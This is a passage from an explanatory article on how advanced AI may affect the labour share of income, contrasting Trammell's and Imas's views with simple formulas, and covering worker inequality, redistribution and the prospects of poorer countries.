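Trammell nevertheless thinks the labour share will probably fall towards zero in the long run. One reason is that many things besides human work will stay scarce, including natural beaches, historical artefacts, minerals, clear flight paths for private jets, and anything under patent. If scarcity makes a share of income grow, there is as much reason to expect growth in mine owners' share as in musicians'. Arts, entertainment and recreation together make up 1.1% of US GDP, and wages in that sector come to less than 0.6%. Mining alone makes up 1.2%.

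Some machine-made goods could also keep their value even when they are plentiful, because people use them to compete. An army with a thousand drones wants more when its enemy has two thousand. But such spending needn't grow forever. Once both sides in a lawsuit have excellent AI lawyers, better ones may hardly affect the verdict.

People also have limited time and appetite. A concert takes an evening, and a meal cooked by a human takes the place of one cooked by a machine. Trammell's second formula includes this cost:

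u = (1 - L) × N(1 - e^-K) + L

Here L is the fraction of a person's time spent on human goods, and N is the quality of what machines offer. An hour spent on human goods is worth 1, and an hour spent on machine-made goods is worth N(1 - e^-K). When N(1 - e^-K) is above 1, people do best by spending no time on human goods, even if those goods are free. At K = 5, this happens once N passes about 1.007. Trammell compares this to people who prefer Waymo's driverless taxis and wouldn't take an Uber even if it were free.

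This formula exaggerates the effect because it counts the tenth hour of machine entertainment as being as good as the first. People get bored, and someone who has played an excellent computer game all day may want to eat dinner with a human. But limited time still restricts how much human service even a very rich person can use.

Trammell's most persuasive objection is that machines will also supply new kinds of goods. He uses Coca-Cola to show what happens when only one good stays the same. Its makers control how much they sell, which puts them in an even stronger position than workers in his first model. Americans now drink several times as much soda as they did a century ago, but the original Coke has not become precious. Its share of US soda sales fell from over 50% in 1940 to under 20% today because other companies invented drinks that people liked.

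He also imagines economists in Mongolia in the year 1000. They could have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend all their extra money on singers, but Mongolians bought cars and smartphones instead.

The first formula can show how much the human share of spending depends on such inventions if its machine-made part is changed to N(1 - e^(-K/N)), where N is the ceiling on what machine-made goods can add to wellbeing. With L still at 1, humans receive 9% of spending when K and N are both 10. If K rises to 100 and nobody invents anything new, N stays at 10 and the human share rises to 99%. If K rises to 100 and inventions raise N to 100 as well, the human share falls to 1%.

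Coca-Cola may not be a good guide to how people feel about other people, because they look to each other for things, such as being listened to, that they don't expect from a soft drink. Trammell grants that no machine may ever replace Lionel Messi or the chess champion Magnus Carlsen for their fans, but he sees no sign that attachments like these have ever taken over the economy. Evidence on the American labour share supports his view. The economist Joachim Hubmer found that richer households spend more of their money on labour-intensive goods, yet the labour share fell as the country got richer, because new technology kept creating new uses for machines.

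The last reason is that rich people can compete for status in different ways. Workers benefit if rich people compete by hiring large staffs, but rich people can also compete by owning sports teams, rocket companies or simply more wealth than their rivals. Those who prefer this second kind of competition save more. Suppose these savers start with 1% of all wealth, and their fortunes grow by 5% a year while everyone else's grow by 2%. They will own about 15% of all wealth after a century and 77% after two, and they don't need to hire anyone if robots can build more robots.

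Imas told Patel that tycoons have usually ended up spending their money on things like libraries, partly because they die. Trammell replied that heirs and foundations have broken up great fortunes in the past, but that this might stop if people lived much longer.

### The disagreement between Imas and Trammell

Imas first said that he and Trammell were asking different questions. He was asking where jobs and spending would go in rich countries, and Trammell was asking what would happen to the labour share in the very long run. Trammell objected in the comments below Imas's essay that AI will make existing goods cheaper, make people richer and invent new goods all at once. Both think richer people buy more human service when the range of products is fixed, but they disagree about whether new machine-made products will outweigh that effect.

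Computing power shows how hard this is to predict. The number of transistors in the world has grown at least a trillionfold, yet according to research Patel cited, the share of the economy spent on computing has been falling. That fits the first model, in which abundance makes things nearly worthless. But Patel also noted that renting an H100, an AI chip, cost more in June 2026 than three years earlier, even though better chips had come out since, because AI had created new uses for old chips.

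They also disagree about which jobs to count. Trammell mostly discusses performers, who have always been a tiny part of the economy. Imas thinks performers are the wrong comparison. A doctor now spends hours on insurance forms, and AI could take over the forms, the scans and the diagnosis. If patients would still pay more to hear the result from a person, Imas would count the whole job as relational.

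He is right that performers are too narrow a group, since a nurse's presence can matter as much to a patient as a singer's does to a fan. But his 50 million workers include many whom customers would happily see replaced by machines, such as waiters who only take orders. Neither that figure nor the 1.1% for arts and recreation measures how much people would spend on human work if machines did it equally well.

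Imas and Trammell also disagree about what the habits of the rich show. Imas points out that billionaires buy handmade clothes and hand-prepared food, though they could afford any machine-made alternative. Trammell answers that rich people in the Middle Ages also spent heavily on human service, while Americans earning $40,000 a year, who are in many ways richer, spend a smaller share of their income on it. Today's billionaires may hire chefs because nobody has yet invented something they would prefer. But medieval lords had no factory-made goods to turn down, so billionaires' choices are better evidence of a preference for human work.

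### A few stars or many workers

Even a high labour share might not help most workers. Trammell notes that the earnings of a few top entertainers could keep it high while everyone else's share of income shrank.

How evenly the money spreads depends on what people buy. A singer can sell the same recording to a hundred million listeners, so fans can all choose the singer they like best. A nurse can look after only a few patients at a time, so even the best nurse leaves most patients to others. If people spend their extra money on care, teaching and restaurants, it will reach many more workers than if they spend it on famous names. Live music falls in between. Ozimek observes in Agglomerations that bars in almost every American town pay terrible bands to play.

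Even if there are plenty of jobs, they may not pay well. Imas told Patel that most of the American telephone operators who lost their jobs to automatic exchanges between 1920 and 1940 found other work, but at lower wages. If AI displaces office workers quickly, millions of them could apply for the same jobs in childcare and hospitality. Ozimek concedes that pay for many workers could fall below the least they would accept.

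Whether these goods can support human incomes also depends on who owns the machines. If only the richest 1% of Americans, about 3.4 million people, could afford human service, each would need about fifteen staff to employ the 50 million workers in Imas's sectors. Ozimek once ate at a restaurant where two men were employed only to open the front door and greet customers by name. An economy could create many jobs like that, but workers with so few possible employers would have little power to refuse bad terms.

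If income is spread more widely, ordinary families can also hire tutors and eat out, which creates more jobs and gives workers more choice of employer. Ozimek therefore supports redistribution and a wage subsidy, in which the government tops up low pay. A subsidy can raise wages to a decent level when demand for human work is weak, but it can't help if there is no demand.

Korinek and Juelfs would go further and separate income from work. They argue that if machines produce enough, society should phase out paid work, starting with people who produce little and dislike their jobs, and support everyone through a basic income or shares in companies. People who enjoy their work could continue without relying on it for income. Imas worries that people who depend on a government cheque would be at the mercy of whoever is in power, and thinks owning shares is safer.

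### Poorer countries

Imas says his argument works best for rich countries, where growing incomes can pay for the move into relational work. Many poorer countries depend on making goods for rich ones. If robots in Ohio can sew shirts more cheaply than workers in Bangladesh, the Bangladeshi workers lose their customers, and their neighbours can't afford to hire them for relational work such as therapy.

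Relational services are also hard to export, because the customer and the worker usually have to be in the same place. Tourists can travel to a waiter, and nurses can emigrate if another country lets them in. A tutor in Manila can teach a child in London by video, but the child's parents may want proof that the tutor isn't an AI. Handmade goods are easier to export, though buyers may also want proof that a person made them.

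AI could still make poorer countries much better off. Imas mentions that mobile banking is more common in Nigeria than in Germany, where people already had older ways to bank. A village without a doctor might gain more from an AI doctor than a city with hundreds of doctors. Such gains would improve people's lives without creating much demand for their work.

Trammell mainly advises these countries to buy shares in the companies that will profit from AI, through a national fund or by helping citizens to invest, while also training people to use the technology. If the returns are as high as he expects, even small savings could buy a great deal later. Patel doubted that countries such as Nigeria own much of the AI industry now, and worried that privately held companies would capture many of the gains. Trammell replied that such companies make up well under a fifth of the total value of American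 firms, excluding the smallest. But the countries that most need to invest also have the least money to do so. Nigerians who did own the shares would have an income from AI, but it would come from owning machines rather than from anything only humans can do.
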